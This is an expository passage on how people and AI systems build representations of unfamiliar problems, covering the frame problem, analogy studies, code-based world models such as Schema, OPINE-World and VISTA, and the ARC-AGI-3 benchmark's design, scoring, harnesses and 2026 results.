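The person wants the model M whose best plan, π_M, earns the most reward R in the real world, W. The effort of constructing the model, C_c, and the effort of solving it, C_s, must together stay within a limit, C_max. Nagy and colleagues call this the on-demand objective. Unlike Ho and colleagues, they don't subtract effort from the reward, so it matters only when it would exceed the limit.

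Suppose the limit is 10 units of effort. A detailed model yields a reward of 90 but takes 9 units to build and 4 to solve. A rough one yields 80 and takes 3 units to build and 5 to solve. A robot should use the detailed model, because its engineer has already built it and solving it takes only 4 units. A person has to both build and solve the model, so they should use the rough one, which takes 8 units in total, because the detailed one would take 13.

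The formula doesn't remove the frame problem, because a person who compared every possible model would use up the budget on the comparison. Nagy and colleagues suggest that people avoid this by using analogy to reuse models they have built before.

### Analogy as a partial mapping

Nagy and colleagues give the example of a child who gets a first email account and hears from a parent that the password is like a key. The child already has a model of locked doors. Nagy and colleagues describe the analogy as two functions between decision problems. The function f matches states of the door to states of the account, and g matches actions on the door to actions on the account. For example, f matches "locked, no key" to "logged out, no password", and g matches picking up the key to recalling the password.

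The match is exact if it doesn't matter whether the child acts first and translates afterwards or translates first and then acts:

f(T(s, a)) = T′(f(s), g_s(a))

T gives the next state for the door, and T′ gives it for the account. The subscript on g means an action's counterpart can depend on the state. If the child starts without a key, picks one up and then translates the result, the state is "logged out, password in mind". Translating first and then recalling the password leads to the same state, so the condition holds.

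The mapping from keys to passwords fails when a child gives the key away. Handing over the only key leaves the child without one, which translates into no longer knowing the password, but a child who tells a friend the password still knows it. The mapping is therefore partial, meaning that the condition has to hold only for the states and actions that matter to the task. It is still useful, because the child can infer from it that a similar password won't work, that clicking the login button without a password is pointless, and that a thief with the password could read the messages.

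In 2002 Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto showed that when two problems have exactly the same structure, the best policy for one translates into the best policy for the other. The child then doesn't have to plan or build a model. Nagy and colleagues imagine a mental library of reusable parts, including "door", "key" and "stairs", which people combine in new situations and which become more abstract with use. But a part that has always worked can mislead people in a new combination. For example, someone who has learned that chairs are for sitting on would be wrong to sit on one displayed on a museum pedestal.

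The proposal is a sketch without experiments. For simplicity, it assumes that the child already knows in detail how the new situation works and lacks only a convenient way to describe it. In the email case, the parent supplies the hardest part by naming the key.

### When people miss the better description

In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested how people solve a problem when nobody points out which of its features matter. Their participants read about a doctor whose patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their way, and weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided.

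Some participants had first memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road to it would go off under a large force, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive together. The general corresponds to the doctor, the roads to the paths of the rays, and the small groups to the weak rays. When the experimenters hinted that an earlier story might help, 92 percent of participants found the solution. Without the hint, only 20 percent did, although they had learned the story minutes before. Most people could evidently work out the mapping once they knew which story to use, but didn't notice on their own that the story was relevant. Finding the relevant story among one's own memories is another case of the frame problem.

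Wording alone can make a problem hard. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the puzzle has 27 states because each disc can be on any of the three pegs. Kenneth Kotovsky, John R. Hayes and Herbert Simon (1985) gave people versions with different stories but the same states and moves. In some, three monsters passed globes of different sizes to one another. In others, the monsters kept their globes and changed the globes' sizes. One rule in these versions was that if two globes were the same size, only the larger monster could change its globe.

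The hardest version took people nearly half an hour, about 16 times as long as the easiest, which took less than two minutes. Kotovsky and his colleagues attributed much of the difference to the effort of learning and applying the rules, which left little capacity for planning ahead. People could have made the hard version easier by drawing three pegs, one for each globe size, and treating each monster as a disc. But Hayes and Simon had found earlier that people mostly adopt whatever representation the instructions suggest, as they do when they start the domino puzzle by placing dominoes.

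### World models that networks learn

A world model is an agent's internal account of how its environment responds to actions. For a long time, designers either wrote a machine's world model themselves, as with the rules of chess, or had a neural network learn it from a great deal of experience. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learned its model without being given the rules for how the game unfolds. One network turns the observation into a list of numbers, another predicts how an action changes those numbers and what reward follows, and a third estimates how good the position is and which moves look promising. The program then searches through imagined moves. Training doesn't require the numbers to reproduce the observation, so MuZero can ignore anything that doesn't affect reward or play.

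Dreamer, whose third version Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns to reconstruct what it sees, and it trains on its own predictions. According to Nagy and colleagues, models that keep only what one task needs often fail after small changes to the environment. Reconstruction helps somewhat, they add, but a new goal or layout can still cause a severe drop in performance. Both kinds of network also need far more experience than a player gets in one sitting with an unfamiliar game.

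### Schema: an account written as a program

Since 2024, researchers have had language models write the world model as computer code. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "executable world model" for Python code whose functions express the agent's current hypothesis about its environment. A person can read such a model, and the agent can correct one line without retraining a network. In WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, the designers still supplied a list of the objects and their properties. In several systems from 2026, the language model chooses the objects and properties too.

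Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that does this. They tested it on text games, on a large maze and on the unexplained puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which consist of grids of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The language model's weights stay fixed, and it works through four operations in whatever order it chooses:

1. *Hypothesise.* The model writes a program that turns the grid into objects, attributes and relations, and states what each action does to them. Given the current observation, an action and its own record of anything not visible on the screen, the program predicts the next observation and updates the record.
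2. *Certify.* The harness runs the program on every action taken so far, compares its predictions with what happened and lists each mismatch. The model uses the list to repair the program.
3. *Plan.* The harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that leads to a target. The model sets the target, which can be the presumed goal, a halfway point or a situation that would test a doubtful rule. The search uses no moves in the real game.
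4. *Act.* The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns the surprise to the model.

In one game, the player carries a key that has to match the goal. When the model's program was replayed against 139 recorded moves, it got 138 right. On the other move, it predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The model added a rule for a tile that changes the key's colour, and the program then matched all 139 moves. A search through 795 different states then found a 15-step plan to finish the level.

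Checking the whole history prevents a repair from damaging something that already worked. In a version without this check, the model changed its rule for telling which piece was selected, because the marker on one piece was hidden. With the new rule, the program's correct predictions for the first level fell from 16 out of 16 to 1 out of 16. Stopping at the first surprise also matters. Without this feature, the model assumed it could use a refuelling station more than once and committed to 43 actions. The station vanished after the first action, but the harness carried out the other 42, and the player ran out of energy. When Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, its score on ten hard games fell by 10 to 21 points out of 100.

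The model's choice of representation can also save many actions. In another game, the player must join pieces at their connectors without letting their bodies overlap, and one of the pieces grows. Schema's program stored bodies and connectors as separate sets of cells, worked through the possible arrangements, and finished the level in 279 actions. A version that described the game in ordinary prose went over the connection rules repeatedly and took 1,219 actions.

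A text game called P-3 gives a more direct view of how the model discards a poor description. The player has to discover which strings of the letters a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule:

1. "a" was acceptable, so the model guessed that strings had to end in a.
2. "ba" was unacceptable, so it added that they also had to begin with a.
3. "ac" was acceptable although it doesn't end in a, so the rule was wrong.
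4. The model then switched from the position of the letters to their number, and proposed that a string needs more a's than b's.
5. It tested this with "baa" (acceptable), "abba" (unacceptable) and "cad" (acceptable), and went on to classify eight new strings correctly.

As in the domino puzzle, the solution was to count and ignore position. But the model got immediate answers to questions it chose, while someone laying dominoes never gets a clear sign that position is the wrong thing to think about.

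Schema can also reuse what it has learned. In the maze, it found that the player slides across ice until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a new room with ice, added the room's layout to its program, and planned a 38-step route that worked exactly as predicted. None of the program's 58 existing functions and classes had to change. This case is easier than that of the general and the doctor, since both rooms belonged to the same game and the program already contained the rule.

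Schema's check works against simplification in one respect, because the program has to predict the visible result of every move, whether or not it matters to the goal. A person in Ho's maze can forget obstacle C, but a flickering ornament that Schema's program doesn't explain counts as a mismatch. Predicting everything visible is feasible on a grid of 4,096 cells. Nagy and colleagues similarly noted that earlier systems that tried to recover nearly all the rules avoid the frame problem by leaving out very little, but scale poorly to more complex environments.

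### OPINE-World: keeping track of what is unclear

A program has to make a definite prediction, even when the evidence supports several. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) therefore combines the program with notes in ordinary language and a set of counts. The notes can include vague suspicions, such as "colour may matter for this object". The counts show how often each outcome followed when the agent tried a given action on a given type of object in a given context.

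The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation should always have the same effect. Mixed results mean the agent is treating two different situations as one. To measure how mixed the results are, the system first estimates the probability of each effect as (1 + its count) / (m + n), where n is the number of trials and m is the number of possible effects. It then calculates the entropy of those estimates, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means every effect is equally likely.

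Suppose an agent clicks on blue tiles six times, and three change colour while three don't. The estimated probability of each outcome is 4/8, so the entropy is 1. The system multiplies the entropy by the number of trials to decide which puzzles to work on first, and the language model looks for a distinction that would explain the results. Perhaps only the three tiles that changed were next to a red one. Splitting the trials this way gives two groups with consistent results. In each group, the estimates are 4/5 and 1/5 and the entropy is 0.72, so the system keeps the distinction. In a similar situation, Keramati and Brunskill's program, described earlier, prompted its designer for help.

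The counts also guide exploration. Each combination gets a priority of 1 − c/(1 + n), where c is the count of its most common result and n is its number of trials. An untested combination scores 1, one with a single trial scores 0.5, and one with three identical results scores 0.25. An agent that only pursued its presumed goal might never try some of these actions, because a plan can't include an effect the program can't represent.

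The rest of the cycle resembles Schema's. A function extracts the objects from each frame, the program predicts how they will change, and a wrong prediction stops the current plan. The system then gathers a few more examples of the error before the language model rewrites the code. The system also turns its current guess about the goal into yes-or-no conditions and searches for a way to satisfy them. Even if the plan fails, the agent learns something about a part of the game that probably matters.

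Courtis and colleagues' OPINE-World compares predictions with selected properties of the extracted objects, whereas Schema compares them with the observation itself. OPINE-World can therefore ignore decorative details, but if its extraction function leaves out a property that matters, the replay can't directly reveal an error in that property. The agent will detect the omission only when it leads to a wrong prediction about something the agent does track, such as a reward that doesn't arrive.

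### VISTA: keeping every frame

Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, take a different approach and postpone the choice. A player often can't tell which details will matter later, and a summary written now may omit them. VISTA therefore stores every frame of the game in its original form, including the short animations between moves. The language model doesn't write a program. Each turn works like this:

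1. The model receives a picture of the current screen and the list of available actions.
2. It can retrieve any earlier frame, enlarge any part of it, or read the exact colours of selected pixels.
3. It says in words what it expects its next action to do.
4. The harness carries out the action and stores the resulting frames.
5. The model describes what changed, and can update two files of notes, one on how the game works and one on the current level.

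In one game, the board reset and the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. In another, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple mark and so determine which way each block faced.

Even when earlier frames are stored, the model has to judge what is relevant, because it looks back at a frame only if it suspects the frame contains something useful. But a mistaken judgment does less damage when the original is still available. Adding the stored frames and the tool for inspecting them raised VISTA's score from 70 to 94 out of 100, well above its score with the notes. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in three dimensions, however, the model needed more than twice as many actions, so its performance also depended on how clearly the picture showed the objects.

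*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises the question of whether requiring a capable model to write a program helps at all. VISTA's results show that a strong model can do well without writing one, at least on public games that may have been in its training data. In Schema's comparison, a program worked better than prose, but the test used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both teams also tested GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort on the 25 public games, where it scored 96.7 out of 100 with Schema and 99.0 with VISTA. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of writing a program.

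### What the designers still supply

The three systems receive an interface, and the language model works out the objects, the rules and the presumed goal. The interfaces are generous compared with what a robot's camera provides:

| | Schema | OPINE-World | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | colour number of every cell, with pictures on request | the rendered frame | an enlarged picture, with exact colours on request |
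| Actions | a list, without their effects | a list, without their effects | a list, without their effects |
| Feedback | level completed, failed or game completed | reward | win or game over |
| Memory | program, notes and full history | notes, counts, program and full history | every frame, two files of notes and action history |
| Method | tools for replay, search and checked action, in any order | a fixed cycle, the formulas for uncertainty, and a division into objects, actions and contexts | tools for looking back, and instructions to predict before acting and describe changes afterwards |

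VISTA also instructs the model to complete the game in as few actions as possible. The instruction doesn't specify what completing a particular game involves, but it indicates that the game has an end and that wasted moves count against the model.

The language model also brings a great deal from its training. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, mention that a VISTA agent compared one game to peg solitaire and a Schema agent compared another to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. Gick and Holyoak's participants missed this kind of analogy, though here both the new game and the familiar one were puzzles.

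Schema and OPINE-World also rely on the games being deterministic, which their designers could assume because they knew what sort of games to expect. If a game involved chance, no program of this form could predict the outcome, and Schema's plans would keep stopping at unexpected results that no repair could prevent. OPINE-World would treat the mixed results as a sign that it was missing a distinction and would keep looking for one, much as a curious agent keeps watching a television that shows random pictures.

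## ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

The 25 public games that GPT-5.6 Sol played with Schema and VISTA belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that ARC Prize released in March 2026. Its predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of static puzzles. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to a new grid. The examples showed what sort of answer to give, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player also has to discover the goal.

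### What the player sees and can press

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the benchmark, describes the screen as a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After every action the player receives a new frame, or several in a row if something moves across the screen. Nothing changes while the player thinks, so quick reactions don't help. The controls are five keys, an undo and a click on any of the 4,096 cells, and each game uses some of these.

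Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps the games' names secret because they could give away the goal, and publishes only four-character codes such as ls20. Every language model in an official test gets the same short prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and explains how to reply. The human testers had about as much information as the models, since the organisers asked them to solve each environment as well as they could.

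The design rules require at least six levels per game. The first is easy and shows without words how the game responds, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the game ls20 does this. On the first level, the player moves around and uses an object to change a key's shape until the key opens the exit. The second level adds items that refill a limited supply of steps. On the third, the key's colour matters too, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the level.

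"Key" is the researchers' word for it. ARC Prize doesn't allow recognisable pictures of keys or flowers, and it also excludes letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". Designers may rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge:

- *Objects.* Things hold together and persist, and they can move, collide and hide one another.
- *Geometry.* Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated or connected, can have holes, and can lie inside or outside one another.
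- *Physics.* Things fall, bounce and keep moving.
- *Agents.* Some things act with a purpose.

Like the plain-block version of Dubey and colleagues' game, ARC-AGI-3 removes the help that recognisable objects give but leaves the more general assumptions in place. Those assumptions are human ones, because people designed the games for other people.

Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To compare two games in the set, the designers ask whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, if each game takes 100 lines to solve separately and a single 100-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar.

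The benchmark has 135 environments. The 25 public ones are for demonstration. They are easier than the others for both people and machines, and they leave out much of what the others contain. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" environments to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of a leak because the frames pass through the tested company's computers. It reserves the remaining 55, which are fully private, for its competition.

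### What "humans solve 100 percent" means

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments, a figure that results from how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and ARC Prize included it only if at least two of them, playing separately, completed every level. Environments that fell short went back to their developers. The figure therefore does not mean that a typical person can solve every environment.

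Some hard games can meet this threshold of two finishers out of ten testers. If each tester has a 30 percent chance of finishing a game, the probability that nobody finishes it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, and the probability that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 12 percent. The game therefore passes about 85 percent of the time, even though most people fail it. But six or more testers finished many of the environments, so such games don't make up most of the set.

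Each tester tried about nine games in a 90-minute session at a centre in San Francisco. Testers earned at least $115, plus $5 for every game they finished. The organisers prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on one game and cut them off after 30. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Each person had one attempt per game, though they could restart a level. The analysis excludes people who clicked through games with little effort and attempts of 30 actions or fewer, so it misses some people who gave up quickly.

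OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) provides a better guide to ordinary human performance. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent, and reported this alongside its models' scores on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a modest human score, but the scoring rule would lead anyone to expect a result well below 100 percent.

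### How the score works

ARC Prize scores action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs to solve a new environment, compared with people. For each level that an agent finishes, the score is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. ARC Prize sets h to the median number of actions among only the people who finished that level, using the higher of the middle two when there is an even number of people. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 0.01 for the level instead of 0.1.

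Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and an unfinished level earns 0. The following example has made-up action counts for an agent that finishes the first three of five levels, each with twice as many actions as the baseline:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
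| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.5. The weights add up to 15, so the agent's score for the environment is 1.5/15, or 10 percent. If it had matched the baseline on the same three levels, it would have scored 6/15, or 40 percent. That is also the most it could get, because an environment's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, however fast the agent was. The benchmark score is the average over all environments. (The paper's formula and examples use five levels, although its own design rules require six. It also gives the highest possible level score as 1.15, but its formula squares that number, which makes 1.32.)

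The game score therefore combines how far an agent got with how efficiently it played. An agent can score 20 percent on a five-level game by matching people on the first two levels and then getting stuck, or by finishing all five with about 2.2 times as many actions as people. Readers can distinguish these very different failures only by looking at the separate level scores.

The count covers only actions that affect the game. An agent can reason for an hour or run thousands of simulations between two moves without lowering its score. But in official tests, ARC Prize stops the agent on a level once it has taken five times the median number of actions that people needed. An agent that finishes a level just inside the limit earns 0.04.

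### Searching without understanding

ARC Prize has a good reason to count actions, which became apparent in a preview competition in the summer of 2025. It used six games, three of them hidden from the entrants, and ranked entries by how many levels they finished. The number of actions served only to break ties. The winner, StochasticGoose, trained a small neural network during play to predict which actions would change the picture, and finished 18 levels of the hidden games. The third-placed entry, by Rudakov and colleagues, did not learn at all. It works like this:

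1. The program divides the frame into connected regions of a single colour. It hides anything that looks like a status bar, because otherwise a step counter would make every frame look new.
2. In games with clicks, it sorts the regions into five groups according to how much their size, shape and colour suggest a button.
3. It turns the rest of the image into a short code that identifies the state. If two routes lead to the same picture, the program recognises it as the same place.
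4. It keeps a map of the states it has seen, with the actions it has tried in each and where they led.
5. It tries an untested action from the most promising group. If the current state has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that does. When no reachable state has any, it moves on to the next group.

On a screen with 20 regions, for example, the program has about 20 clicks to try instead of 4,096. It never forms an idea of the goal or the rules. It finishes a level when an untested action happens to complete it.

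When Rudakov and colleagues ran the search program for eight hours at a time, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. In the official test it solved only 12 levels of the hidden games, compared with 16 in these runs, because a bug made it repeat actions that reset the game. The best language-model entry, which used GPT-4.1 to write code, solved 5 levels of the hidden games, one fewer than an agent that acted at random. This was partly because each move had to wait for the model, so the entry made only about 4,000 moves per game, while the rules allowed up to 96,000. But the search program still solved 10 levels of the hidden games when it was limited to 4,000 moves per game.

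The search relies on built-in assumptions, including that a patch of one colour is an object and that small, conspicuous objects are worth clicking. It also needs deterministic games in which nothing important is hidden. On later levels of ls20 and ft09, there were too many states to explore.

The scoring rule ARC Prize adopted for the full benchmark removes most of the reward for this method. If people typically finish a level in 50 actions, an official test stops the agent after 250. ARC Prize also ran random players for up to a million steps to check that they couldn't finish any level after the first. It accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The tutorial levels are an exception, and a random player solves the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts.

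### How the scores rose in 2026

All the scores in this table come from the semi-private environments:

| Model | When in 2026 | Test condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March, at launch | official harness | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | official harness | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | official harness | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

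The other models that ARC Prize listed at launch scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent, which means they finished hardly any levels. If every game had five levels, an agent could reach 0.50 percent by matching people on the first level of about four of the 55 games and finishing nothing else.

ARC Prize, which now calls its own minimal harness "Standard", published both of Astra's scores on the day OpenAI launched the model. The higher score soon circulated next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, and the technology news site TNW made the same comparison in its first report. TNW later pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, Sol scores 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent.

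The public games are easier than the semi-private ones, and anybody can study them, write a harness around them or train a model on them. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set. To show that public scores can be misleading, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 percent on the public set by replaying the moves of human players. It never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect scores on these games with Schema and VISTA are therefore much weaker evidence than Astra's 99.9 percent on games that OpenAI's developers had not been able to study.

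### What each harness keeps between moves

A language model has no record of its previous turn unless the harness sends it one. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*, did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and found two causes in the official harness.

A model of this kind reasons privately before it answers. The official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had the earlier frames, its own moves and the short comments it had sent with them, but not the reasoning behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

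The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, no more than 42 frames fit. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of a game called vc33. A model that took as many actions could lose the frames from the start of the level before it reached the end. It would also lose its comments from those turns, unless it had repeated them in later replies.

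OpenAI changed both, using settings it also uses in its own products. One setting keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the conversation when it gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it generated a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, it finished all six levels. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model and gives no separate score for each setting. Still, neither setting is specific to ARC-AGI-3 or to games.

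ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines two conditions that correspond closely to the two sides of this experiment:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | discarded after each move | kept in a form that only the provider can read |
| Notes in the model's visible replies | carried forward if the model chooses to keep them | carried forward |
| Long conversations | up to the model to preserve what matters | compacted by the provider's software |
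| Intended use | comparing models under identical conditions | measuring a model with the memory features its provider built for it |

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
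| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The 99.9 percent is the best of six results, but the others are so close that choosing the best makes little difference. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt.

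In the bottom row, which is the most informative, Astra had reasoning turned off and scored 61.5 points more with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. If that setting does prevent private reasoning, the adapter had almost none to retain, so most of the gain must come from how it handles a long conversation.

Oddly, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none when it used the Standard harness. This may be because a model that can't reason in private does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and one run at each setting isn't enough to confirm this guess.

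### Doing the designer's work or restoring memory

Some people conclude from gaps like this that a harness does part of the work designers have always done for machines, so whoever built it deserves part of the credit for a high score. Others conclude that the official harness took away something every person has, and that a better harness only restores it.

ARC Prize has good evidence for the first reading. The program that replays human moves contains the solutions and nothing else. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* describes a less extreme case, from the separate list where anyone may report their own results on the public games. An entry from ARC Prize itself, a harness with as much human knowledge as possible built in, scored 95.3 percent. ARC Prize holds that general intelligence won't need such help with each new kind of task. The official leaderboard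 is meant to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, so it excludes systems specially prepared for these games.

ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses before the launch. They worked with three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and could not see the others. A team at Duke University let the model run Python code to search and rearrange its own history of play. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on BP35.

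The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes from this that the model could evidently perceive the frames and use the controls, since it played TR87 almost perfectly once it had the right method. It also concludes that success with a hand-built harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports the first conclusion better than the second. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the Duke harness did carry over to one new game, TR87, though not to BP35. The harness gave the model a general way to consult its past, which it had lacked and needed at some point in TR87.

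The memory interpretation fits better for the two settings that OpenAI tested and for the Provider Adapter. The human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, rather than keeping only a note written after each action. ARC Prize points out that they had no code interpreter or scratch pad, which is a reason not to compare them with Astra in another harness, PRO-LONG, where the model wrote and ran its own programs. By the same reasoning, the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because it brings the model's memory closer to what the testers had.

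However, the adapter isn't neutral. Deciding what to keep when a conversation gets too long is a version of the frame problem. With the Standard harness, the model has to make that decision in its own notes, while with the adapter it relies on a summarising method that OpenAI's engineers designed and trained their models to use. They did that work once for every task, without knowing these games, so it is more like giving the model a general ability than telling it what matters in a particular game.

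Memory alone doesn't produce high scores either. In May 2026, an adapted version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness with memory and tools for running code, scored only 5.2 percent on the public games. With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public set, and a few weeks later Astra scored at least 96.7 percent on the harder set with similar memory. Even with the Standard harness, Astra's score was eight times Sol's. Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra must come from the models themselves, though an unknown share of it may be due to OpenAI's training on similar tasks.

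TNW is stricter, objecting that the 99.9 percent score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. But OpenAI also sells the adapter's features, as TNW acknowledges, and any developer can switch them on. The objection is stronger against a harness built for this benchmark. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built, up from a score of about 30 percent. Judging that result would require knowing which games it covers and what Nvidia's engineers knew about them.

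### The 2026 competition and a successor

ARC Prize's annual competition gives some independent evidence on how much hand-built machinery helps. According to *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, ARC Prize's rules page, entries run without internet access, so they can't use Astra or any other commercial model. Entrants must publish their code to win money. The $700,000 grand prize goes to the first agent that scores 100 percent and carries over to the next year if nobody wins it.

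In the first round of interim prizes, which closed on June 30, all three winners ran small open models on local hardware, as ARC Prize reports:

- *The Duck*, from Tufa Labs, took first place with a version of Qwen that has 27 billion parameters. The model writes and runs Python code as it plays and can look at the board as a picture, as a grid of characters or as separate regions. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages. The team found that hand-crafted tools made the model play worse.
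- *Reki* came second. It shows recent frames to a Gemma model, which replies with a description of what changed and up to four actions. The harness updates a memory of the model's reflections about every ten steps. Its fallback rules prefer to click on small, button-like shapes in rare colours, much like the rules in Rudakov's search program.
- *forge* came third. It puts a similar agent into a larger framework that can propose several actions and choose between them. Its best run had all these extras turned off.

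Two of the three winners thus did best with less help from their designers. This doesn't show that such help is useless in general, because the reports come from a few competitors and concern small models, and Reki did well with its click rules in place.

The second round of interim prizes closed on September 30, but the competition remains open until final submissions are due on November 2, 2026. ARC Prize plans to announce the results on December 4. The previous year's contest, which used the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, drew 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24 percent, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. Nobody won that contest's grand prize, which required 85 percent.

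The benchmark has little room to measure further improvement in the leading commercial models. ARC Prize accepts that Astra meets the standard the games were built to set, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games are small and deterministic and each has a fixed goal, unlike most of what people deal with.

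ARC Prize was preparing a successor before any model had reached 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview from launch week, reports that work on a fourth version had begun and that a fifth was planned, with a new release each year if progress justified it. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Counting actions won't be enough to score open-ended innovation, because an open-ended task has no final level at which to stop the count.

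## How people and models differ when both succeed

A player who pushes a block against a wall five times may be testing an idea, carrying out a plan or persisting in a mistake, but the list of moves is the same in each case. ARC-AGI-3 bases its scores on such lists. To find out what players understood, Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They compared the recordings with the written reasoning of language models that had played the same games.

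### How the researchers dated a moment of understanding

The team recruited paid participants online. After a tutorial on the controls, each person had ten minutes to finish a practice game, and anyone who failed could not continue. The team asked the rest to play three games, with up to an hour for each, and to say everything that went through their minds. After about ten seconds of silence, a message on the screen reminded them to keep talking. The collection contains 144 finished games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions.

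The team compared these with 250 games played by language models, 100 with a plain interface and 150 with a harness. For most comparisons, they used the 119 games that models finished with VISTA, Schema or OPINE-World.

Two of the researchers listed the rules of every game, 354 in all, of which players could finish without knowing 34. In one game, for example, clicking a green support removes it. For each rule and player, the team looked for two moments:

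- *The trigger*, when the rule first took effect. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that detected this inside the game.
- *The recognition*, when the player first showed a correct understanding of the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts and moves for it. A clear statement counted, and so did a purposeful action whose result ruled out other explanations. Setting off the rule by accident or finishing the level did not count.

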